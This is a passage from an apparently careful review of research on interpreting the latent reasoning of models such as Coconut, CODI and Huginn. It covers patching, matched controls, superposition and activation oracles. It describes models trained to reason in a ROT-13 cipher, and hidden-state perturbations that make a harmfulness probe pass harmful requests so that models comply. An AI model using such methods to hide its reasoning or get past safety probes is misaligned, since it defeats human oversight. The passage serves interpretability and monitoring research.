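They read each hidden state with ordinary vocabulary projection and with what they call the coda lens, which runs the state through the model's two closing layers before projecting it. In an ordinary transformer, projections from successive layers tend to approach the final answer gradually, but in Huginn they swung back and forth on every pass. After the fourth core layer, ordinary projection returned words such as "friendships" and "impulse", while the coda lens returned 6, 5, 1, 7 and 2 from the same hidden state. After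 the first core layer, ordinary projection returned digits and the coda lens returned variants of "answer". The fourth layer's output feeds both the next pass and the closing layers, which may explain why its format differs.

A researcher who used only vocabulary projections or only probes could have concluded that half the hidden states were meaningless. A nonsensical projection is therefore weak evidence that the hidden state holds nothing readable.

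For the main test, Lu and colleagues used the better tool for each layer and chose 67 problems that Huginn had solved, all with single-digit results. In 2 × 3 + 1, for example, the intermediate result is 6 and the answer is 7. If the model works in steps, the 6 should rise towards the top of the list first and the 7 some passes later. But both rose together within the first few passes, and the answer generally ranked above the intermediate result. Around the sixth pass the two swapped places in most problems. This might mean the model was revising its answer in light of the intermediate result, but the researchers left that question for later work.

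Lu and colleagues compared the rank of the 6 with that of the word "the", which ranked far lower. But a model about to output a number will favour all ten digits over "the", so the 6 may have ranked high just because it is a digit. Comparing it with an unrelated digit would have been more informative. Huginn also solves only 19% of these problems. When it had to answer GSM8k questions immediately, its accuracy rose from 3.1% with 4 passes to 4.9% with 32, then stopped improving. When it could write out its steps, it scored 24.9%, or 38.1% under more flexible marking. There may have been little latent reasoning to find, though Lu and colleagues do not rule out that some exists in a form their tools miss.

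BlueDot Impact's *Interpreting Latent Reasoning in the Depth-Recurrent Transformer*, a 30-hour project from an AI safety training programme, reached a somewhat more hopeful conclusion with the same kind of lens. The model was adding 732 and 359. The decoded token for the third digit of the answer was 0 until the 23rd pass, when it changed to the correct 9. The probability of the 9 kept rising after that, and the model gave 1091. An observer could therefore tell that stopping after 16 passes would have given the wrong answer. The lens shows successive guesses at the digit and when the model settled on the answer, but no intermediate steps, such as a carry.

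### The influence of written solutions

Coconut and CODI learned from written, step-by-step solutions, while Huginn learned its looping computation in general training on text. This may explain much of the difference in how readable their latent thoughts are. When Liang and Pan removed both the part of CODI's training that teaches the network to write out the steps and the term that ties latent reasoning to that part, the late intermediate states disappeared from the latent thoughts. Removing only the tying term left them in place. Shen and colleagues had earlier found that CODI's latent thoughts no longer decoded into anything meaningful when a separate network served as the teacher and CODI itself never learned to write the steps.

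Training on written material seems to have a comparable effect outside arithmetic. *LatentRAG* (2026) describes a system that looks up documents to answer questions, with both its reasoning and its search queries in latent form. It learned from the written reasoning and queries of earlier systems. Its training did not force the latent vectors towards the vocabulary, but their projections still contain words related to the first query, then the second, and eventually the answer. A reader could infer from these topical words what the system is looking up, but not why.

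Dilgren and Wiegreffe caution that their encouraging results may be a product of training on gold traces, and that projection could fail on models that learn latent reasoning during general training. Huginn, the closest available example of such a model, reasons too poorly without written steps to test this. It has only 3.5 billion parameters, yet it is the largest model in any of these arithmetic and logic experiments.

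## Testing decoded content with interventions and matched controls

A readable number in a latent thought may have no effect on the answer. It could be left over from training on written solutions, like the possible 28 in Walt's problem, or be a copy of a number the model has already used. The model may also recompute the value from the question instead of reading it from a latent thought. For example, Liang and Pan found that the bridge state in the fifth latent thought was readable but had almost no influence on the answer.

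Researchers can test decoded content in two ways. They can change a latent thought and see what happens to the answer, which tests whether the model uses the decoded value. They can also compare the model with a matched control, a model trained the same way but without the feature under study, to test whether a readable pattern comes from latent reasoning at all.

### Activation patching step by step

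In notation adapted from *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026), activation patching at layer l copies a hidden state from a source run into a target run:

h(target run, layer l) ← h(source run, layer l)

The layers above l then process the new state as if the model had computed it.

Take the earlier recruitment problem, in which a team of 3 gains 5 members, the resulting 8 recruit 16 more, and the answer is 24. Suppose vocabulary projection shows the 16 at the fifth latent thought. A patching experiment would go as follows:

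1. Run the model on a source problem in which the team starts with 5 members. The intermediate values are now 10 and 20, and the answer is 30. Save the fifth latent thought.
2. Run the model on the original problem up to the fifth latent thought.
3. Overwrite that thought with the saved one and let the model finish.
4. Compare the answer with the prediction, which is 8 + 20 = 28.

The predicted answer, 28, differs from both the original answer (24) and the source problem's answer (30). Getting 28 would therefore show that the model took the 20 from the patched thought and combined it with its own 8. An answer of 30 would suggest that the thought contained the source problem's final answer, and an unrelated number would suggest that the patch had only disrupted the computation.

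Two further patches serve as checks. Patching in a thought from another problem whose second value is also 16 should leave the answer at 24. Patching in a random vector measures how often answers change when the patch carries no relevant content.

### Two stored values in CODI

The most detailed patching experiment on CODI used a version built on Llama-3.2-1B. The experimenters wrote 20 templates like the recruitment problem and filled them with numbers from 1 to 10, producing 1,000 test problems with two intermediate values each. Vocabulary projection showed the first value at the third latent thought and the second at the fifth. Both values had high probabilities even when the model's answer was wrong.

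The experimenters made each patch by averaging latent thoughts over several source problems, which keeps what those problems share and blurs the rest. Replacing the third or fifth thought with an average from problems with the same intermediate values left accuracy unchanged, while using an average from problems with different values lowered it noticeably. Neither replacement had any effect at the other positions, and replacing the last two thoughts with random vectors did not reduce accuracy.

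The experimenters then patched only the fifth thought and counted how often the model gave the exact answer that the new value implied. The model almost never gave this answer without a patch, and gave it much more often with the patch than with a random vector, even when the source problems came from different templates. Even so, the predicted answer did not appear very often. The question still contained the original numbers, so the model could work out the original answer from them.

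In a further test, the experimenters averaged the question's hidden states over 50 versions of the same template, so that the model could no longer get the specific numbers from the question but still had the structure of the problem. Accuracy fell from about 55% to almost zero. Restoring the original latent thoughts raised it to about 20%, and so did inserting averaged thoughts from other problems with the same two intermediate values. Averaged thoughts from problems with different values did not raise it. The model therefore seems to use little from its latent thoughts here beyond those two values.

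This is direct evidence that a model uses numbers decoded from its latent thoughts. But it comes from one small model and from problems that always have two intermediate values in the same two places. The experimenters treated the work as a short exploratory project and expected more capable models, trained on broader tasks, to be harder to interpret.

### Readable values in the control models

*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* tests whether readable values come from latent reasoning by training Coconut and CODI alongside several controls, first with GPT-2 Small and then with Llama-3.2-1B.

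The most important control, pause-as-thought, follows Coconut's curriculum, but at each position where Coconut would receive its previous hidden state, this model receives a learned vector that is the same for every problem. It can still compute at these positions by attending to the question, but it lacks the feedback loop that defines latent reasoning. A mixed-curriculum version of Coconut keeps the loop but trains on a stage other than the current one 30% of the time. Two more controls, the base model and a model trained only to write out its steps, have no latent training. The researchers inserted thought positions into both.

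The researchers applied vocabulary projection at seven positions and checked whether it returned a correct intermediate value. The table gives the average rate at which it did so on arithmetic, along with each model's accuracy before and after the researchers removed its latent thoughts.

| | GPT-2: value found | GPT-2: accuracy | GPT-2: thoughts removed | Llama: value found | Llama: accuracy | Llama: thoughts removed |
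|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.4% | 1.4% | – | 30.7% | 7.7% | – |
| Written steps | 28.2% | 41.9% | – | 27.4% | 53.3% | – |
| Pause-as-thought | 62.1% | 26.4% | 21.4% | 58.2% | 26.8% | 3.9% |
| Coconut | 45.4% | 35.7% | 7.7% | 72.5% | 33.2% | 12.1% |
| Mixed-curriculum Coconut | 42.1% | 30.8% | 39.1% | 9.0% | 51.7% | 49.4% |
| CODI | 41.5% | 41.8% | 25.6% | 30.2% | 44.6% | 23.5% |

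With GPT-2, the pause model has the most readable values, yet its accuracy drops by only 5 points when its thought positions are removed. With Llama, the mixed-curriculum model has the fewest readable values but the highest accuracy of the four models with thought positions. Decoding the base Llama model yields correct values about as often as decoding CODI, even though the base model solves hardly any of the problems. A high rate of readable values therefore doesn't show that a model uses latent recurrence or performs well.

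However, the averages understate how readable CODI is. With GPT-2, its values appear at rates of 70 to 75% at every second position and about 0.5% at the positions in between. The pause model's rate is 59 to 66% at all seven positions. CODI is therefore more readable at its best positions, and its accuracy is also higher.

The researchers also looked for an ordered scratchpad by checking whether each thought matched the written step at the same position. CODI's match rate fell from 64% at the first position to 15% at the third and 3% at the fifth. The researchers take this as evidence against an ordered scratchpad, but the test is too strict to support that conclusion. A model that stores its first value at the third thought and its second at the fifth, as in the patching experiment, would fail the test even though its values are in order.

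CODI's alternating pattern also disappeared when the researchers used Llama. Their Llama version of CODI rarely showed a correct value at the third position (0.8%), whereas the patched model, built on the same base model, stored its first value there. A value's location evidently depends on the particular trained model, so a decoder that works on one model may fail on another trained with the same method.

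Attention patterns, which Shen and colleagues also used to interpret CODI, were no more specific. In the control study, the position just before the answer attended substantially to the thought positions even in the base model and the written-steps model, neither of which had learned to use them.

### Removing and restoring latent thoughts

On ProsQA, removing the latent thoughts barely changed most of these models' accuracy. With GPT-2, Coconut fell from 98.0% to 97.8% and CODI stayed at 80.0%, but the mixed-curriculum model fell from 96.0% to 91.8%. With Llama, no model's accuracy changed. Dilgren and Wiegreffe had already found that stopping the latent thoughts early made little difference on logic puzzles.

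On arithmetic, by contrast, most models lost many points without their latent thoughts. Surprisingly, the mixed-curriculum model with GPT-2 improved by 8 points. A plausible explanation is that it wrote out its solutions instead, because its training kept returning to the stage where it writes every step in words. Its accuracy of 39.1% is close to the 41.9% of the written-steps model.

Removal takes away content and also changes the form of the input. Comparing it with Dilgren and Wiegreffe's averaging test helps separate the two effects. The table shows the accuracy lost on arithmetic, in percentage points.

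| | Thoughts removed | Thoughts replaced by averages |
|---|---|---|
| Coconut, GPT-2 | 28.0 | 26.0 |
| CODI, GPT-2 | 16.2 | 31.5 |
| Coconut, Llama | 21.1 | 5.8 |
| CODI, Llama | 21.1 | 25.0 |

The two research groups trained their models separately, so small differences mean little. But for Coconut with Llama, removing the thoughts harms performance almost four times as much as replacing them with an average. That model seems to need something in the thought positions but to make little use of problem-specific content. For CODI with GPT-2, replacing the thoughts with an average does more harm than removing them, perhaps because the average supplies misleading values, whereas without thoughts the model can work from the question.

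A model may also manage without its latent thoughts because it has a backup route, even if it uses them when they are present. To check for this, *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* uses causal tracing, a form of patching that starts from a corrupted run. The researchers run the model on the original problem and again on a partner problem with a different answer. They then repeat the partner run with some hidden states restored from the original run, and measure how far the output returns to the original:

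recovery = 1 − D(patched) / D(corrupted)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original output probabilities. It is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. A recovery of 1 means the restored states bring back the original output completely, and 0 means they have no effect.

On arithmetic with GPT-2, Coconut's average divergence was 10.2 in the corrupted run. Restoring all the latent thoughts at the most effective layer reduced it to 3.2, compared with 4.9 for restoring the question. For CODI, the divergence fell from 10.5 to 5.4 with the thoughts restored and to 4.2 with the question restored. Restoring the latent thoughts can therefore move both models towards the original answer even when the corrupted question has a different answer. On ProsQA, restoring Coconut's thoughts only reduced the divergence from 15.3 to 14.2, while restoring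 the question reduced it to 1.6, so the model was hardly using its thoughts on these puzzles.

With Llama, CODI's thoughts still had a clear effect on arithmetic (8.0 to 5.7), but Coconut's had a smaller effect (8.5 to 6.8). This fits the small loss from averaging in the table above.

### Influence in a few directions

In the same study, the researchers then looked for the parts of a latent thought that affect the answer. For each thought, they computed the gradient of the model's error, which gives the direction in which a small change to the vector would alter the error most. They collected these gradients over many problems and kept the smallest set of directions that accounted for 95% of the gradients' total strength.

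A latent thought in GPT-2 Small has 768 dimensions. On the ProsQA logic puzzles, an average of 12 to 33 directions were influential, depending on the model. On arithmetic, the number was 36 for CODI and between 122 and 142 for the others. In Llama-3.2-1B, which has 2,048 dimensions, one or two directions were enough on ProsQA, while arithmetic took about 168 for CODI and 300 for Coconut. The phrase "a few directions" is therefore accurate for the logic puzzles, but on arithmetic the directions are few only relative to the size of the whole vector.

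To test these directions, the researchers split each thought h into a part inside the influential set, h_B, and a remainder, h_⊥. They then changed the strength of the first part:

h ← h_⊥ + α · h_B

Setting α to 0 deletes the influential part, and values up to 100 amplify it. On arithmetic, deleting it lowered every model's accuracy, while deleting the same number of random directions had almost no effect. On ProsQA, deleting it did not reduce accuracy, but strongly amplifying it changed answers in Coconut and the pause model more often than amplifying random directions did.

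The researchers conclude that models depend on latent thoughts to varying degrees, rather than either using or ignoring them. The deletion results on arithmetic support this well. The amplification results on ProsQA are weaker evidence, because a vector with one component multiplied by 50 or 100 is unlike anything the model normally receives. Testing such a vector shows that a thought could affect the answer, but not that it usually does. The method also identifies which directions in a latent thought influence the answer without showing what those directions mean.

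### Changing one step at a time

Li and colleagues applied their zeroing test to each latent thought in Coconut and CODI, using GPT-2, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-4B. After each zeroing, the model recomputed the later thoughts.

Zeroing one latent thought changed 10 to 20% of arithmetic answers or more in several of the models. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, the rate mostly stayed below 10%. The effect varied by position and often peaked at a middle thought. Larger base models were less sensitive, perhaps because they rely less on latent thoughts or because they recover better from damage. Some answers may also have changed because zeroing disrupted the model's processing, rather than because the thought's content was missing.

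The researchers then traced how a disturbance to one thought affects later ones. They zeroed thought t, stopped the model at a later thought s, and measured how much the probabilities for the correct answer had shifted. They repeated this for every pair to map the influence between steps. For comparison, they divided written solutions into up to six steps and ran the same test on them.

In written solutions, each step mostly affected the next one, but in latent reasoning, influence often skipped steps. In Coconut, it frequently went straight from an early thought to the last. If a translation lists the thoughts in order, readers may assume that each step follows from the one before, which can be wrong for these models even if every decoded value is right.

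### Perturbation, swapping and shortcuts in larger models

In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested Coconut on four models with seven to eight billion parameters and concluded that its latent thoughts are placeholders that encode little reasoning.

In the perturbation test, the researchers first trained a probe to distinguish harmful from harmless requests using a model's hidden states. They then made the smallest change to a hidden state that would make the probe classify a harmful request as harmless, and checked whether the model now complied. In Llama 3 8B, changing the written reasoning succeeded 50% of the time and changing the latent thoughts 5%. In Llama 2 7B, the rates were 58% and 0%. The contrast was weaker in Qwen 2.5 7B (12% and 10%) and Falcon 3 7B (12% and 0%). In a similar test, which tried to make the models express a happy personality, changing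 the written reasoning also had large effects, while changing the latent thoughts had almost none.

In the swapping test, the researchers gave each model the latent thoughts or written reasoning from a different question in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

| | Written: accuracy before and after | Written: answers changed | Latent: accuracy before and after | Latent: answers changed |
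|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 62.8% → 43.4% | 52.8% | 60.9% → 61.0% | 17.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 75.2% → 25.3% | 73.1% | 39.7% → 40.6% | 7.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.2% → 37.3% | 62.3% | 71.3% → 69.9% | 11.4% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70.5% → 23.7% | 74.9% | 74.4% → 71.0% | 23.1% |

These models did not need latent thoughts that matched the question. But they had learned latent reasoning only on PrOntoQA's logic puzzles and were then tested on harmful requests, personality questions and exam questions. That training did not teach them to put useful content about law or biology into a latent thought. Dilgren and Wiegreffe found that smaller models ignored their latent thoughts even on PrOntoQA. We can therefore infer little from these results about models trained on tasks where they need latent thoughts, such as arithmetic.

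The shortcut tests checked whether Coconut learns superficial patterns. In one, Zhang and colleagues used Coconut to train Llama 3 8B on exam questions whose correct answer was option C about 75% of the time. On a balanced test, about 70% of the model's wrong answers were C, compared with about 30% after ordinary training.

In the other, they used HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts, and gave every training question a passage related to its correct answer. The model trained with these passages scored nearly 100% when the test passage favoured the correct answer, 13% without a passage, and almost 0% when the passage favoured a wrong answer. A model trained without them scored just over 60% in all three conditions.

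Coconut can learn a shortcut, but these experiments don't show that latent reasoning makes shortcuts more likely, because they compare training sets rather than training methods. The researchers note that errors caused by the passages rose from 20% after the first pass through the data to nearly 100% after the second, when latent thoughts were introduced. However, further training on the biased data could also explain the rise. Comparison with a model trained on the same data with written reasoning throughout would show whether latent thoughts contributed.

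Models trained with other methods may depend more on their latent thoughts. For example, *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026) reports that zeroing its own model's latent thoughts reduces accuracy.

### Whether one latent thought holds several paths

A latent thought could in principle hold several possible next steps at once; researchers usually call this superposition. A decoding that returned only the most prominent step would then be incomplete.

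Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, give a small example in the style of ProsQA. Rex is a dax, all daxes are both wugs and zugs, and all wugs are blickets. The question is whether Rex is a blicket or a gorple. A model that writes its steps has to choose between wug and zug, and choosing zug leads to a dead end. A model with superposition could hold both wug and zug in its first latent thought and reach blicket in the second. This is breadth-first search, which explores all the options one step away, then all those two steps away, and so on.

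Hao and colleagues argue that Coconut learned to search this way without being instructed to. They made the model switch to words after different numbers of latent thoughts and examined the probabilities it gave to the possible next categories. Several categories had substantial probability early, and the probability then concentrated on those leading to the answer. With more latent thoughts, the model also produced fewer nonexistent links and ended at the wrong category less often.

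*Reasoning by Superposition* (2025) proves that such a search is possible. It treats the puzzle as a graph whose nodes are categories and whose arrows are the "every … is a …" statements. Starting from a root node r, let V_c be the set of all nodes reachable within c steps. The paper constructs a two-layer transformer whose c-th latent thought is

t_c ∝ the sum of u_v over all nodes v in V_c

Here u_v is the embedding of node v, and ∝ means the sum is rescaled to a standard length. In the example, the first thought would be an equal mixture of dax, wug and zug. To compute the next thought, attention finds every arrow that starts at a node in the mixture and adds the node it points to. A feed-forward layer then removes weak, accidental components and gives the remaining nodes equal weight. After enough steps, the mixture contains whichever of the two proposed answers is reachable.

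The number of steps needed is D, the graph's diameter, which is the greatest shortest-path distance between any two nodes. For a comparable model that writes discrete steps, the best known result is on the order of n² steps for n nodes. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, not that Coconut's training finds them. A follow-up, *Emergence of Superposition* (2025), analyses how such weights could arise during training on the same kind of graph problem.

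The matched controls weaken the evidence from trained models. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* repeated the probe by adding the word "Every" after a given number of latent thoughts and measuring the probability of each candidate category. Between two and four thoughts, the spread of these probabilities, on a scale from 0 (all on one candidate) to 1 (equal), fell from 0.48 to 0.14 in Coconut with GPT-2 and from 0.48 to 0.13 in the pause model, which has no feedback loop. The share of problems where the top candidate was correct rose from 63% to 93% in Coconut and from 72% to 97% in the pause model.

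So the pattern does not depend on feeding hidden states back into the model. Both models might still carry out some parallel search within their layers. But Coconut also keeps its accuracy when the latent thoughts are removed, so its answers probably do not come from a search in those thoughts.

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues looked for superposition in three kinds of model. The first kind needs no special training and uses Soft Thinking, which feeds a language model a weighted mixture of token embeddings in place of a single token. In QwQ-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, replacing a mixture with its most likely token left the hidden states almost unchanged, with an average cosine similarity of 0.996 (1 would mean that they point in the same direction). One reason is that a typical mixture was about as concentrated as 95% of one token and 5% of another.

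The researchers therefore built even mixtures and gave them to Pythia-1B, a smaller model. Its last layers still settled on a few tokens, while a copy with random weights did not. The tendency grew gradually during the model's original training, which suggests that training a model to predict the next token makes it commit to one.

For the second kind, they fine-tuned GPT-2 and three SmolLM2 models with Coconut. Removing the latent thoughts lowered accuracy on ProsQA by at most 1.0 percentage point. Under vocabulary projection, the final answer was the strongest category from the start, with no progression through the intermediate categories. In a model that wrote its steps, the correct next category ranked highest until the end, when the final answer did. The fine-tuned Coconut models seem to compute the answer while processing the question and then keep it through the latent thoughts.

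The third kind, small models trained from scratch on a simplified ProsQA with a 40-token vocabulary, did show signs of superposition. Their intermediate thoughts assigned most of the probability to the correct next node but a substantial share to other reachable nodes. Without latent thoughts, a two-layer model's accuracy fell from 94.5% to 13.8%.

That drop is weaker evidence of use than it looks, because the training may explain why accuracy fell so far below the 50% that guessing between the two options would give. The training taught the model to name the first node after one latent thought, the second after two, and so on, so a model with no latent thoughts may name an early node instead of either option. The projections are therefore better evidence for superposition here than the drop in accuracy.

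Width mattered more than depth in these small models. With about 15 million parameters, a two-layer model with 768 dimensions reached 96.0%, while a twelve-layer model with 320 dimensions reached 72.4% and did almost as well without its latent thoughts (70.0%). This fits the theory, since a narrower vector can keep fewer nodes distinct.

Li and colleagues tested a looser form of superposition, in which a latent thought keeps both possible final answers open. They used yes-or-no questions on which a model gave different answers in repeated runs, and scored each thought by the smaller of the two probabilities:

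SS(t) = min(p_yes(t), p_no(t))

An SS near 0.5 means that both answers are still open, and an SS near 0 means that one dominates. When the researchers scored the two answers in the model's normal answer format, SS was low from the first thought. When they read the same thoughts through a separate, fixed prompt, SS was much higher and dropped only at the last thought. A model can thus lean strongly towards one answer while its hidden state still contains information about the other, and the amount of competition observed depends on the readout. The researchers had also selected the questions because the models were undecided about them.

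### Which disagreements are real

Several of these disagreements come from differences in the tasks. On ProsQA, different research groups removed the latent thoughts from fine-tuned models and found almost no effect. On arithmetic, removing, averaging and patching latent thoughts all had clear effects in most models. Latent thoughts can therefore be placeholders on one task and store intermediate values on another, even in models trained with the same method.

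Differences in training explain much of the disagreement about superposition. Superposition in the theoretical construction and in small models trained from scratch is compatible with its absence in fine-tuned models, which start from a network that has already learned to commit to one token. Training does not explain the disagreement over whether GPT-2 trained with Coconut searches ProsQA in parallel, because Hao and colleagues and their critics used the same base model, training method and puzzles. The critics have the better case, since their interventions show that the model does not need the thoughts in which the search supposedly takes place.

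Results also conflict on whether CODI's latent thoughts improve accuracy at all. In the study that patched CODI, a three-mode model scored 36.7% on grade-school arithmetic when it answered directly and 41.6% with latent thoughts. In Dilgren and Wiegreffe's three-mode CODI model, built on the same Llama base, latent thoughts lowered accuracy by 2.4 points. The first model, unlike the second, was also trained on common-sense questions, but neither result explains why the other differs.

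Researchers also draw opposite conclusions from similar results. Chang and colleagues transplanted complete sequences of latent thoughts from one problem to another, which changed 2.5% of answers, compared with 95% for written reasoning. They still interpret this as successful transfer of a reasoning plan, because the latent transplants scored higher on a measure of whether the answer shifts towards the source problem's answer (48.3% against 30.0%). If random shifts would go towards that answer half the time, 48.3% is no better than chance. Zhang and colleagues also found that swapping latent thoughts changed few answers, but concluded that the thoughts had little influence. Their conclusion fits both sets of data better.

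Chang and colleagues have stronger evidence that latent thoughts can be steered. A small step in the direction that most increased the probability of the correct answer changed 24.1% of answers, compared with 10.7% when they removed all the thoughts. Because they used the correct answer to choose the direction, this result shows that a latent thought can carry a signal that changes the output, but not that the original thought contained a readable reasoning step.

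The findings from the patching experiment and the matched controls are compatible. Patching showed that one CODI model uses two specific values. The controls showed that similar values are readable in models without latent recurrence, so reading them can't establish how a model reasons. The control study restored whole hidden states but did not test individual values in the pause model. Patching a 20 over a 16 in the pause model would test whether it also uses the numbers that vocabulary projection finds in it.

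## Translating activations into sentences

Vocabulary projection only ranks single tokens, so it can return "24" for one of CODI's latent thoughts but not "the distance Walt walked on Tuesday". A translator is a language model that takes another model's hidden state as input and describes it in sentences, which can express a relation, a doubt or a plan that would rarely fit into one token. But a translator can also write a plausible sentence about a vector it has failed to decode, so it needs stricter checks than a projection does.

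### Putting a hidden state into a prompt

The simplest translator needs no training. Patchscopes, a framework that Ghandeharioun and colleagues published in 2024, copies a hidden state from one run into another, as activation patching does. The difference is that the second run uses a prompt designed to produce a description:

1. Run the model on the original text and save the hidden state at one position and layer.
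2. Write a second prompt that lists a few names, each followed by a short description, and ends with a placeholder word.
3. Run the model on the second prompt, overwriting the hidden state at the placeholder with the saved one.
4. Let the model continue the text, so that it describes the placeholder as if it were the next name on the list.

If the saved state came from a passage about Neil Armstrong, the continuation might be "the first person to walk on the moon".

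Prompting a model to describe an activation, without training it to do so, relies on its ability to make sense of a vector in an unusual place. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic report that such a model wrote nonsense when they put a later layer's activation where it expects a token embedding. They judge that training a model to describe activations works much better than prompting alone.

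### Training a model to answer questions

LatentQA, a method from Pan and colleagues, trains a translator model to answer questions about activations. Each training example has an activation, a question and the correct answer. The researchers know the correct answer because they take the activation from a conversation in which an earlier instruction determines what the assistant will do. In one example, a user has asked for a logical paradox about quantum mechanics. The question is how the assistant engages the user, and the correct answer mentions paradoxes and quantum mechanics. The translator receives the activation and the question without the conversation, and learns to produce the answer.

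Karvonen and colleagues call such models activation oracles. They found that oracles answer better if first trained on a task that needs no hand-made labels, such as reproducing the text that came just before an activation.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built oracles from Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, and found them unreliable. Rewording a question shifted the scores by about 10% in either direction. In one test, some of the oracles trained on millions of text passages ignored the question and tried to reproduce the preceding text. Another oracle, asked about a conversation on bypassing electronic locks, gave a confident explanation about making a brand name memorable. The researchers used a minimal training procedure with one narrow dataset, so better oracles are probably possible.

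A more basic problem is that researchers can write correct answers only when they already know something about what an activation encodes. For anything else, they have to hope that the oracle's skill generalizes.

### Attempts on latent thoughts

Models such as Coconut and CODI learn from written solutions, which could also supply labels for a translator. SIM-CoT (2025) uses them while training the latent reasoning model itself. It adds a decoder, a second language model that receives one latent thought and must write the corresponding step of the reference solution. In simplified form, training minimises

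L = L(answer) + λ · the sum over steps k of −log p(step k | latent thought k)

The first term penalises wrong answers, the second penalises latent thoughts that the decoder can't translate into the right step, and λ sets the balance between them. In the problem about John's lawn, the decoder would have to be able to write "4 − 2 = 2" from the first latent thought and "2 / 0.5 = 4" from the second. Coconut and CODI don't require this of individual thoughts. The model can answer questions without the decoder, but researchers can keep the decoder to read the latent thoughts.

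This method makes latent thoughts readable by design, though the model might store the readable step in one part of the vector and compute its answer from another. Researchers would still need to intervene on the decoded step to test whether the answer depends on it. The method also changes the model during training, so it can't translate the thoughts of a model already trained without it.

For existing models, a translator has to learn from finished latent thoughts. iter.ca's *Latent reasoning oracles research notes* describe an attempt to train such a translator, called an oracle, for a version of CODI built on Llama-3.2-1B. Its three training tasks were predicting how removing a reasoning step would affect the final answer, predicting that answer early, and working out the original question from the latent thoughts and the answer.

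The oracle's interpretations were "mostly coherent but wrong". When asked what the model was thinking about, the oracle output "72", the final answer to the problem. The experimenter thinks the oracle learned to find the answer but learned little about the steps, because all three training tasks involved the final answer. Vocabulary projection did better on the same model, giving higher probabilities to numbers from the correct solution than to incorrect numbers.

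This is very thin evidence. The notes, which are labeled unpolished, cover one small model that only does arithmetic and give no accuracy figures for the oracle. They show how one choice of training tasks can fail, but not whether latent thoughts can be translated in general.

### When the translator guesses

An oracle that always names the final answer still takes something from the vector, but a translator can also ignore the vector and work out a plausible step from the question. Suppose an experimenter gives a translator the text of Walt's problem and CODI's second latent thought, then asks what CODI is computing. Any translator that can do arithmetic could easily reply "It adds 4 and 24 to get 28," which would match the gold trace even if the vector contained random numbers.

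One remedy is to replace the question with a general request to describe the vector. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do this, arguing that a description is stronger evidence when nothing in the prompt suggests its content. If a researcher asks an oracle whether a model represents the user as Russian, a yes could be a guess, but an unprompted mention of Russian is harder to explain that way.

Withholding the question doesn't rule out guessing, however, because the hidden state carries information about the text. A capable translator could compute 24 from a vector that encodes "4 miles" and "six times as many", even if the original model never did. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their translator could make inferences beyond what an activation encodes.

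Another control is to shuffle the activations. The experimenter keeps the translator's prompt the same but supplies a vector from a different problem. For a correct description d, a prompt q, the right vector h and a shuffled vector h′, the difference to measure is

gap = log p(d | h, q) − log p(d | h′, q)

If the gap is close to zero, the translator was about as likely to produce the description without the right vector. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a related comparison. They trained some translators on activations paired with the correct descriptions and others on randomised pairs, then measured the difference in final training error. They used this difference to choose how strongly to insert the activation into the prompt, not to verify individual descriptions.

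Shuffling shows that a translator uses the vector, but the translator may use it only to identify the problem and then solve the problem itself. Problems that the original model gets wrong help test for this. In Bailey's allowance problem, for example, Coconut apparently added 40 instead of subtracting it. A translator that reads Coconut's reasoning should describe the addition, while one that solves the problem itself would describe a subtraction.

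### Recovering reasoning from a cipher

Translations of hidden states are hard to score because nobody has a complete list of what a hidden state encodes. In *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, Fang and Marks (2025) created a case where the correct translation is known. They trained the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B to reason in ROT-13, a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places along in the alphabet, so "Paris" becomes "Cnevf". Applying the cipher again restores the original text, so the researchers could check their results against the true reasoning, although their decoding method didn't use the key.

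To train the model, the researchers built about 85,500 examples from its ordinary responses to user prompts, converting the reasoning into ROT-13 and leaving the final answers in English. They fine-tuned the model with a low-rank method, which makes limited changes to the weights, and did not alter the matrices that convert between tokens and vectors. They had first tried prompting several open-weight models to reason in ROT-13 without any training, but this failed.

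The test consisted of 50 questions about state capitals that identify the state indirectly. One is about the capital of the home state of the first American woman in space, so the model has to identify Sally Ride and then California before it reaches Sacramento. The model gave the expected answer to 72% of the questions. Its encoded reasoning named the right person in 73.5% of cases and the right state in 83.7%, allowing for small spelling errors. These figures are approximate because the answer key contains mistakes, such as listing New York as the birthplace of Elizabeth Blackwell, who was born in England. The mistakes don't affect the decoding test, which compares each translation with what the model wrote.

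Fang and Marks began with vocabulary projection. As the model wrote a word in cipher, projections from its intermediate and late layers often returned the same word in English. The probability of the correct English word peaked at around layer 58 of 80. They then built an automatic pipeline:

1. Project the hidden state at every position in the reasoning onto the vocabulary, keep the closest token and drop repeated words.
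2. Remove tokens whose scores fall below a threshold.
3. Tell a smaller Llama model, with 8 billion parameters, that the remaining text is a corrupted transcript, and ask it to reconstruct a readable paragraph.
4. Ask a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to score the similarity between this paragraph and the true reasoning from 0 to 10.

For a question about the US president in 1905, the output of the second step included "figure out capital city state where US president 190 was born". The "190" is the first token of "1905". Roosevelt, New York and Albany then appeared in a sensible order. Layer 40 returned mostly fragments such as "autiful" and "ahoma", with an occasional relevant word.

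Transcripts from layer 58 scored much higher than those from layer 40. Averaging over layers 54 to 62 made little difference, but filtering out low-scoring tokens improved scores significantly. For comparison, the grader also scored the raw cipher text and pairs of transcripts from two randomly chosen questions. The second comparison matters because every question has the same form, so a paraphraser could earn some points just by writing a generic paragraph about state capitals.

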